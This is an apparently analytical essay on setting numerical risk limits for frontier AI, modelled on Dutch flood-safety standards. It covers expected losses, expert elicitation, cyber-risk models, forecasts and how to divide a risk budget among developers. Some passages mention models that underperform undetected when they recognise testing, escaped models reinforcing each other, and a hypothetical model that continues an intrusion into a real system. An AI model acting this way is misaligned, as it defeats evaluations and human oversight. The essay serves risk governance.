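
### People who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. Häggström illustrates how counting them changes an expected-value calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, and with that number the same chance means 10 billion expected deaths. Using his estimate in the economic formula would lower the optimal risk from about 2 in 100 million to 1.5 in 100 trillion.

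The Dutch calculation would discount those future lives. Suppose about 130 million children are born every year, for ever, and the regulator values each life equally but discounts it at 5.5 percent a year, the rate behind the 2017 standards. All future generations together then count for as much as 2.4 billion people alive today (130 million / 0.055). Including them makes the limit less than a third stricter. At a rate of 1 percent, they would count for as much as 13 billion people. Van Dantzig's complaint that the safety of later generations should not depend on the interest rate is much stronger here.

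Some critics reject counting people who may never exist. Decision theorists also disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, since a large enough loss can then dominate any decision. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great weight in today's choices, but now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. The illustration supports him, because counting only people alive today already gives an economic limit 550 times stricter than the individual one.

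### The cost of waiting

For a dike, the main cost of safety is construction. For AI it may be delay, and delay has victims too if AI would have cured diseases or prevented accidents. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of these deaths, or 600,000 a year, and that each year of waiting lets researchers make extinction e times less likely. Another year of waiting then saves lives on balance as long as the total chance of extinction is above roughly

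600,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 14,000

If AI ended all death, the cut-off would be 60 million / 8.2 billion, or 0.7 percent. These are total probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. By these figures, even very large benefits do not easily justify a risk of several percent, provided that waiting makes AI safer. If a year of waiting reduced the risk only slightly, the acceptable risk would be higher. If it didn't reduce the risk, waiting would only delay AI's benefits.

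Aaronson's own argument for 2 percent is that other dangers could destroy humanity even without advanced AI, and that AI might protect us from them. If those dangers amounted to 0.1 percent per year and AI would remove them completely, each year of waiting would add a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from other causes. This comparison does not depend on the value of a life or of future generations, because both options carry a risk of extinction. That makes it a serious reply to people who want an extremely strict limit for the sake of future generations. Zamalloa-Chion rejects the premise, arguing that we face no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. The disagreement is largely about facts, namely how large the other dangers are and whether AI would reduce or increase them.

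### Unequal benefits and consent

People behind a Dutch dike benefit from living there, pay taxes for its upkeep and elect the board that manages it. The risk of extinction from AI would also fall on people who never use AI, own no shares in an AI company and have no vote in the countries where these companies are based. Russell has compared the companies' race to Russian roulette and warned that human civilisation could become "collateral damage", according to Fortune (2026).

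The Dutch policy factor β offers one way to set a limit for people who have no share in the benefits of AI. It is ten times stricter for a factory's neighbours than for people behind dikes. If people with no share in the benefits are in the same position as the factory's neighbours, their limit should be 1 in a million per year. Extinction would kill everyone, so a developer cannot apply this limit to bystanders and let willing users take more risk. The strictest limit that anyone is entitled to would have to apply to everyone.

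Sharing the benefits widely would weaken the objection, and cheap medical advances might reach people who never bought an AI product, but people who benefit have not thereby consented to the risk. Häggström finds that medicine's rule of informed consent fits this case badly. If each person had a veto, no large project that affects many people could go ahead, including projects that have made societies richer, but without a veto, some people would bear the risk against their will. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and says this has not happened.

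*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly objects that, without democratic deliberation, AI technologists themselves decide how many deaths are tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments instead decide how much harm they will risk and require developers to demonstrate that their models are safe. A national government can speak for its own citizens, but accepting a risk of extinction also requires some form of agreement from everyone else.

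### False precision

A figure such as 1 in 55 million follows from an invented cost and a disputed value of life, but it looks like a measurement. Participants in the OECD meeting warned that a preference for numbers can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. Zamalloa-Chion worries that a very strict legal limit would encourage developers to produce falsely low probabilities and support them with clever experiments. Existing tests could not check those probabilities because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, they show what a model can do but do not by themselves measure risk.

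Dutch policymakers faced uncertainty too and still chose a number. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Delta Commission recommended the looser standard of 1 in 10,000 instead of the calculated 8 in a million partly because the cost-benefit analysis was so uncertain. The same uncertainty could have justified a stricter standard, since the Mathematisch Centrum had shown that building too high wastes less money than building too low. But the number at least made the choice visible, so later economists could criticise it much more easily than a promise to keep risk "low".

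The closer the actual risk is to the limit, the more precise the limit has to be. If the chance of extinction from AI is around 0.1 percent per year, as Russell's comparison implies, it is 100 times what even the most lenient of the three Dutch criteria allows, so the choice between them does not matter yet. If the chance is 1 in a million per year, it meets the individual limit but is about 55 times the economic optimum, and society would have to decide which criterion to follow.

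## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to test against a limit

A limit on risk works only if analysts can tell whether an activity stays within it. The Dutch started with about fifty years of tide readings from Hoek van Holland and extended the line through them to a water level that the sea should exceed once in 10,000 years. The result depended on which storms they counted. When colleagues of van Dantzig used only storms that had followed similar paths, each halving of the probability took 25 centimetres of extra height instead of 21. If both lines start from the same once-in-50-years level, the level that the sea should exceed once in 10,000 years at 21 centimetres per halving would be exceeded about once in 4,300 years at 25.

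An uncertainty of a factor of two or three is small compared with what analysts of AI face. They also have to estimate events much further beyond the historical record. The Delta Commission's level of 5 metres was only 30 percent higher than the water in 1953. A catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would leave some 100 million people without electricity for about a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, according to GovAI's report series *Threat Modeling*.

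### What a clean record can prove

The tide readings recorded high water, which is far more common than the floods it can cause. Without them, analysts would have had to count floods, and it takes a very long time to demonstrate a low risk that way.

Suppose a system has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of p, a clean record makes the value implausible, and statisticians reject it with 95 percent confidence. The highest value they cannot reject follows from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives

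p ≈ 3 / n

Analysts would therefore need about 300,000 system-years without a catastrophe to show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 per year, the Dutch limit for individuals. A system-year is one system in use for one year. Fifty AI systems in use for three years without a catastrophe provide only 150 system-years, which rules out only risks above 2 percent per year. The system-years count in full only if the systems fail independently. A million copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so they do not count as a million systems.

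A limit on all models together leaves even fewer observations, because each calendar year counts only once. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 63 percent. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few years.) This is an upper bound, and the real chance may be far lower. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions biological weapons as a case where the lack of recent attacks sets such a bound. Twenty-five years without an attack, for instance, would put it at about 11 percent per year.

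Dutch engineers can't confirm a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 per year by observation alone either, because that would take 30,000 years of watching a dike. Instead, they combine the observed frequency of high water with calculations of the dike's strength. AI analysts likewise have to estimate the overall risk from parts they can study separately.

### Splitting an accident into steps

Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of reactor accidents in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows it forward, branching wherever a safety system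 may or may not work. Engineers give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path.

The method assumes that engineers can list in advance what may go wrong. This is much harder for AI systems that people use for almost anything. In an adaptation for AI, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the probability of a harmful scenario is then

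P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors place the estimated risk in a broad band that can span a factor of ten or more. This reflects the uncertainty, but if a legal limit falls inside the band, the assessment cannot show whether the system complies.

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to produce actual numbers. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, it models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. For each one,

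yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete several steps in a row, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, and asks for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did.

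Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attack 50 companies a year. They get in half the time, then reach the important computers in 40 percent of cases, and then manage to encrypt the files half the time. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. With damage of $200,000 per success, the yearly total is

100 × 50 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $100 million

AI can change every factor. It might let 130 groups take part, each with 60 attempts a year, and raise the chances for the first two steps to 60 and 50 percent and the damage to $220,000. The total becomes

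130 × 60 × 0.15 × $220,000 ≈ $257 million

The damage more than doubles even though no single factor rises by more than half. Splitting the risk into factors also shows where a defence would help most. A measure that brought the chance of getting in back to 50 percent would save about $43 million.

### Where the numbers come from

SaferAI first estimated each factor without AI, using police figures, reports from security companies and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. One specialist reviewed each of the nine models. This baseline is the closest counterpart to the tide record but much less reliable. Attackers seldom publish their failures, and victims often don't disclose successful attacks, so the chance of success is especially hard to estimate.

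No data linked an AI model's abilities to any of the factors, so SaferAI used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses this procedure for power plants. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. It asked them, for example, how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with help from an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

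Each specialist made about 50 estimates, giving for each one a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the resulting ranges and multiplied them, which gave a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

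This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, according to SaferAI's summary *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five specialists, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for phishing, and no single factor explained it across all scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the damage appeared to fall. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated specialists' view that current AI tools would hinder attackers. A flaw in the procedure also contributed. The simulated specialists gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed the rare, very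 costly outcomes and lowered the average.

Human and simulated specialists both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. They agreed well on the chances of success, differing by no more than 6 percent on average. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated specialists' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplied together, such differences could make the estimated increase in total damage more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues also see a problem in using estimates from the same kind of system whose risk is in question.

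The humans' answers were uneven too. One specialist gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for easy and hard tasks. Some specialists whose views were far from the group's were at least as confident as those whose views were close to it. The average of the combined distribution was above the range that held the middle half of the outcomes, so a minority of very high values largely determined the average.

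Whether a risk meets a limit can depend on how specialists' estimates are combined. Suppose eight specialists put a yearly risk at 1 in a million and a ninth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million, well within a limit of 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 8,900, far above it. The Dutch rules treat ignorance as part of the probability, which implies using the average, so one pessimist could determine whether the risk meets the limit. Leaving that person out would be a choice about how cautious to be, and van Dantzig had already noticed that such choices can be hidden in the constants used in a calculation.

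The computer model adds its own errors because it treats the factors as independent. An AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the factors are likely to rise together. Suppose each of four factors has an even chance of staying the same or tripling. Damage then rises by an average factor of 2⁴ = 16 if the factors vary independently, but (1 + 3⁴) / 2 = 41 if they always move together. Modelling such links properly takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues note that ten factors have 45 pairs, each of which may need an estimate.

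Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real incidents. It overestimates the damage by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences do not improve, but it underestimates the total by leaving out most possible attacks. Jackson and colleagues reported that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a limit, but not that the risk is within it.

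### An estimate for cybercrime as a whole

A broader calculation shows how large such uncertainty can be without changing a decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model with the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in extra cybercrime damage if anyone could use it.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) provides the baseline, an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is narrower than the spread of earlier estimates, which differed by several orders of magnitude. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate.

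Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion total among ten types of attack and chose the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack to match it. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts, a 10 percent chance of success and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. The increases due to AI are also their own assumptions. About $50 billion of the extra $68 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crime, where AI may also help defenders. If AI prevented three quarters of that $50 billion, the extra damage would fall to about $31 billion.

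Anterola and colleagues compared the estimated extra damage with a reference level of $1 billion a year. If cybercrime without AI causes only $100 billion of damage, the extra damage shrinks in proportion to about $14 billion, which is still far above this level. The conclusion that unrestricted public access exceeds the level is therefore much more robust than the estimate, though it still depends on the assumed effect of AI. If access is limited to vetted customers, whether the damage exceeds the level depends on how well the vetting and monitoring work, for which they had no measurements. To keep the damage below $1 billion, these safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it is with public access.

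The estimate would also be hard to check afterwards. The estimated $68 billion is only 14 percent of the $500 billion baseline, and cybercrime can easily grow or shrink by that much for other reasons. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of tenfold damage, by contrast, is easy to refute because the increase would have to appear in the yearly totals.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a risk figure. Most tests of AI models cover planning and laboratory knowledge. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with the later stages, such as producing a stable agent and spreading it.

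### How far to trust forecasts of catastrophe

For the largest disasters, people's forecasts are almost the only numbers available. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The gap hardly narrowed over months of discussion.

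Spread evenly over the 78 years, these figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500 per year. They differ by a factor of eight, but both are above 1 in 100,000, the most lenient limit that the Dutch criteria imply for extinction. Even the superforecasters' lower figure is about five times that limit, so the disagreement does not affect whether the estimated risk is too high. A more serious problem is that nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, which makes it doubtful that either group can judge such a probability.

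Forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

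These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, which may have been low partly because they expected slow progress. But Todd scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, and harm need not rise in proportion to progress. Faster progress also gives defenders better tools, and safeguards can block access to dangerous abilities.

Asking how much harm would follow if a specific ability became available may work better. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, using a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The respondents first estimated the chance that at least one worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking tools widely available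 to moderately skilled attackers. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Such estimates do not depend on when the ability arrives, so they remain useful even if AI progresses faster or slower than expected.

Newer panels can be much larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts from many countries. A larger panel reduces the influence of individual mistakes, but it cannot remove an error that most members share, such as the one Todd found.

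### What incident data can add

Near misses, meaning incidents that stop short of a catastrophe, could supplement opinion, but Jackson and colleagues note that they are not well documented. A hypothetical example is a model breaking into a real company's system during a cybersecurity test because someone left the test environment connected to the internet.

In a risk model, this would be a precursor, because several steps of a more serious accident would have taken place, although nobody would have died. An event tree for testing would have to include the probabilities that the test environment is open to the internet, that the model carries on regardless, and that the intrusion does serious damage. An analyst who had set the first two probabilities close to zero would have to raise them.

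However, a few such incidents would not be enough to estimate a rate. We would also need to know how many tests could have produced the same error, since four intrusions in 400 such tests would imply a much higher rate than four in 4 million. The incidents would also not show how often an intrusion leads to a catastrophe. SaferAI's nine scenarios all start with a human attacker, so its total could be correct for crime and still leave out accidents of this kind.

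Insurance claims are another possible source of data. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) reports that none of the cyber insurer's losses in the first half of 2026 came from an AI-specific method, such as manipulating a company's AI model. But the share of losses from phishing, other deception and fraudulent transfers rose from 17.7 percent in the first half of 2024 to 85.3 percent two years later. AI can make such deception more convincing, but the claims do not measure how much of the rise it caused. Counting only AI-specific attacks therefore leaves out AI-assisted deception, where SaferAI expected the largest increase.

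The problem is likely to grow. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of security flaws usually do not record whether AI helped to exploit them. As criminals use AI for more of their work, analysts will also lose the ability to compare these attacks with ones made without it. Flood analysts can check their models against past floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

### A hazard that changes within months

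Both the 3/n rule and van Dantzig's line assume that the probability stays roughly constant while the evidence comes in. For the sea, the probability changes slowly enough to meet this assumption. At Hoek van Holland, the probability of the water reaching a given level halves with every 21 centimetres of height, so a sea level rise of 22 centimetres per century takes about a hundred years to double that probability.

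AI models change much faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them on a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
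| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the other models' computing budget, so its result is not fully comparable. Still, only 61 days separated Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, from Mythos Preview, which completed it in most attempts. SaferAI took almost that long to question its specialists about a single scenario.

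The test takes place in a controlled setting, and Anterola and colleagues point out that it does not directly measure how often real cybercrime would succeed. An estimate of harm would still have to account for safeguards and defenders.

Ten attempts per model also give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. Anterola and colleagues list the models without a single success as having a rate below 5 percent, but ten failures only rule out rates above about 26 percent. More computing power raises scores too, and the institute's researchers found no level at which the gains stopped, so a model that fails a test may succeed for an attacker who uses more computing power.

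SaferAI's method partly accounts for rapid progress in AI. Its specialists estimated the risk for a range of test scores, so analysts can enter a new model's score without questioning the specialists again. This works only while more capable models still score higher on the test. The best model solved 55 percent of Cybench when SaferAI ran its calculations in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was around 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy.

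Attackers also respond to defences, which storms do not. Criminals look for the weakest company and try another method if the first one fails. In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader objected that the number of attacks could rise sharply once an attack became profitable, then fall as victims invested in protection. Multiplying separately estimated factors misses this. The reader would rather ask experts directly about the total damage, so that they can account for such reactions. SaferAI replied that specialists find narrow questions easier and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. Both arguments have force, and asking both kinds of question would show whether the answers agree.

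Another difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a dike, may perform worse in a test than it could. Participants at the expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. If a model can then underperform without being noticed, a low score no longer shows that it lacks an ability, and every estimate that relies on the score may be too low.

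### Rough numbers or hidden ones

Supporters of numerical estimates acknowledge most of these problems but reply that leaving out the numbers does not remove them. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, also from SaferAI, describes a typical argument over whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person fears that a model could contribute to more than a million deaths, while the other thinks the chance is about 5 percent and finds that acceptable. They disagree about how large the risk is and how much society should tolerate, and a capability threshold lets both disagreements go unnoticed.

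The nuclear industry's experience supports this reply. When work on WASH-1400 began, a technical adviser wondered whether anyone should attempt it "till we really know how". Critics attacked the result, and the regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the danger than the huge accidents regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident that same year began with failures of that kind. Because the study's assumptions were written down, later engineers could correct them one at a time.

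Nuclear engineers had advantages that AI analysts lack, including components with well-understood behaviour and reactors that changed little for decades. Their example is a good reason to start estimating, but it does not show how soon the estimates will be good enough for a legal limit.

How accurate a risk estimate must be depends on its use. To choose between two safeguards, analysts only need to know which one reduces the risk more, and several imperfect models may give the same answer even if their estimates of the total risk differ widely. A rough estimate is enough to show that a system exceeds a limit when the risk is far above that limit. Showing that a system complies with a strict limit is much harder, because the estimate must also account for everything the analysts may have overlooked.

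Suppose analysts are 99 percent sure that a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is only 1 in 10 million. They allow a 1 percent chance that they have misunderstood the system and that the risk is 1 in 1,000. If ignorance counts towards the probability, as it does for Dutch dikes, the combined risk is

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000101

or about 1 in 99,000. The system just fails a limit of 1 in 100,000, and almost all of the calculated risk comes from the analysts' doubt about their own understanding. As with a soil survey of a dike, further research could reverse the verdict without any change to the system, or confirm that it is dangerous.

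## Dividing an AI risk limit among developers and safeguards

No single developer could work out what it had to do from a limit on the total risk from frontier AI. Dutch engineers face a similar problem with flood standards. Before they can design a dike's slope, they have to divide the standard among the ways the dike can fail and correct for the dike's length. With AI, several companies create the same danger, so someone would also have to divide the limit among them.

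### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the steps inside one company. It starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer must not exceed, preferably stated as a probability combined with a severity, such as a certain chance per year of a certain amount of damage. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, think that regulators should set this tolerance through a democratic process and that developers should publish their own until regulators do.

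The developer then works out how its models could cause harm and translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair combines a capability threshold, such as a test score, with a measurable level that the safeguards must reach once a model crosses the capability threshold. In a fictional example, a model that solves 60 percent of the hacking puzzles in Cybench needs "security level 3", a standard of protection against theft of the model. This protection keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent per year.

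Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capabilities and the safeguards determines the third. A developer with a fixed tolerance and a very capable model can calculate how good its safeguards have to be. If it cannot make them that good, it has to pause development. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice developers can mainly vary the capabilities.

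The link between a test score and a probability has to come from expert elicitation, which SaferAI later tried for cyberattacks. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The Cybench example also covers only theft of the model. A customer could trick the model into helping with an attack without stealing it, so the same capability threshold would need a second safeguard requirement.

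### From a yearly limit to a failure rate

An example with invented figures shows what the calculation would involve. Suppose society decides that frontier AI as a whole may add at most 1 in 1,000 per year to the chance of a disaster with 1,000 or more deaths. This is close to the once in 900 years that the Dutch national line allows for floods of that size. One developer receives 20 percent of the total and reserves a quarter of its share for a single scenario, in which people with little expertise use its model to make a biological weapon:

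Developer's share: 0.20 × 1/1,000 = 1/5,000

Share for this scenario: 0.25 × 1/5,000 = 1/20,000

Suppose specialists expect ten serious attempts a year. Without AI, each would have a 0.1 percent chance of success. With the model and no safeguards, the chance would be 1.1 percent, so the model adds 1 percentage point per attempt:

Added risk without safeguards: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year

Permitted failure rate: (1/20,000) / 0.1 = 1/2,000

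The safeguards may therefore fail in at most 1 in 2,000 attempts. A failure means that the attacker gets as much help as an unprotected model would give. Repeating the calculation for weaker and stronger models gives the pairs that SaferAI's method requires.

| Chance of success the unprotected model adds per attempt | Permitted failure rate of the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 percent | No safeguards needed |
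| 0.01 percent | 1 in 20 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 200 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 20,000 |

The permitted failure rate is only as reliable as the estimate of how many attempts occur each year. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, every failure rate in the table would have to be ten times lower.

Testing could not establish a rate of 1 in 2,000 directly. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a single success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an effort as an attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. At two weeks each, 6,000 attempts would take about 230 years of work. The attempts would not be independent either, because a trick that defeats the safeguards once will probably work again.

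Splitting the safeguards into layers could make a low failure rate easier to verify, but the layers' failure rates can be simply multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If a filter misses 1 in 20 attempts, account monitoring misses 1 in 10 and a check on customers' identities misses 1 in 10, the combined failure rate would then be 1 in 2,000, and a few hundred tests could establish each layer's rate. But someone skilled enough to get past the filter is probably also better at avoiding the other checks. If monitoring and the identity check each miss half of the people who beat the filter, the combined failure rate is 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 80, which is 25 times too high.

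Dutch engineers can divide their limit among failure mechanisms roughly, because doubling or halving a mechanism's share barely changes a dike's dimensions. AI developers could do the same if each extra layer of protection reliably cut the failure rate by a known factor, but nobody has shown that safeguards work this way. Until someone does, a developer can't tell whether halving a share would require a small improvement or an impossible one.

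### Sharing the total among developers

The simplest division gives every developer an equal share. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* counts between three and ten frontier developers, depending on the definition. With five, each could use a fifth of the total risk limit. If five more entered the market, each of the original developers would have to halve its risk even though its models had not changed. Giving each newcomer the same allowance as the original five would avoid this, but it would double the total.

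Each developer's share also has to cover everything it runs, including old models still in use and models that only employees can use. With a separate allowance for each model, a developer could increase its permitted risk by releasing more models, much as the owner of a Dutch chemical plant could meet a limit by splitting the plant in two. A company-wide share needn't require a new analysis for each release, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models.

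If developers got equal shares of the risk limit, one with ten times as many users as its competitor would have to keep each user's average contribution to the risk to a tenth of its competitor's. Shares proportional to use would allow the same average risk per user at every developer, but would let the largest developers create most of the risk.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) offers a possible measure of size, based on how bank regulators weight assets by risk. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by a factor for autonomy and a factor for reach, each between 0 and 1. The result determines how large a safety buffer the model needs. A model with both factors at 1 would score ten times as high as a model trained with the same computing power but with an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.2. However, both factors are relative to the most autonomous and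 most widely used current models. If every model became twice as autonomous, no autonomy factor would change, so the measure is better suited to dividing a total than to checking whether the total is rising.

Letting developers trade shares of the risk limit could make compliance cheaper. If one developer can remove a given amount of risk for $10 million and another needs $100 million, the second could pay the first to do it. Trading would not shift the danger of a worldwide catastrophe from one group of people to another, as it would between two dikes that protect different towns. But risk is harder to measure than emissions. A power company that sells an emission permit can meter its emissions, whereas an AI developer would be selling the difference between two risk estimates, so the developers with the most optimistic estimates would have the most to sell.

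A developer could also shift its allowed risk between scenarios. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget, and a company that concentrates on coding might assign a larger part of it to cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) instead divides a budget among data, hardware and models, and continually updates its estimate of how much each has used. Dividing by scenario fits misuse better, because one attack can depend on data, hardware and models at once.

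The division would need to leave a reserve for new developers. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which is reasonable if their models are well behind the frontier. But in the example, ten exempt developers that each add a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year would together use a tenth of the national or international total. Their risk should therefore still count against the reserve.

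Open-weight models fit the scheme least well. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can run a copy without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The failure rate of those safeguards is then close to 1. In the example, a model would meet the limit only if it added no more than 0.0005 percent to an attacker's chance of success, and no existing test could detect an effect that small. The developer also can't withdraw the model, so it would take up part of the total limit every year, possibly a growing part as people find better ways to use it. A reader of SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* objected that such models may become a larger source of risk than any responsible company. If so, dividing the limit among only the leading companies would miss much of the risk.

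### Failures that strike many copies at once

Adding up shares works well if failures are rare and independent. But copies of one model share weaknesses, so they can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a copy that has a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a serious accident. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one accident is about 1 in 1,000 per year, and two in the same year would be extremely unlikely. If a shared hidden flaw makes them all fail together, the chance of any accident is only 1 in a million per year, but 1,000 accidents would happen at once.

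The expected number of accidents is the same in both cases, so a limit on expected loss would not distinguish them. The shared flaw would even look better under a limit on the chance of any accident. Under an FN criterion that weights accidents by the square of their size, the shared flaw would count as 1,000 times worse. A regulator would therefore need a check on simultaneous failures in addition to the developers' shares, much as the Dutch drew one FN curve for the whole country. That check would have to cover filters, training data and software that several developers use.

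Models in combination can also create more risk than the sum of their developers' shares. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers may combine two models with different strengths, and that several models that had escaped control might exchange code or reinforce one another's behaviour. A developer assessing only its own models would not find these dangers, which is another reason to leave part of the total limit unallocated.

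### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in a baseline situation. Marginal risk is usually easier to assess, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the total. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace when the correct outcomes are unknown for both. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

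Developers use marginal risk to decide what to focus on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). It makes little sense to restrict a model for providing information that is already available in any library.

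A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Using the one that includes existing models allows total risk to reach an unacceptable level through a series of small increases.

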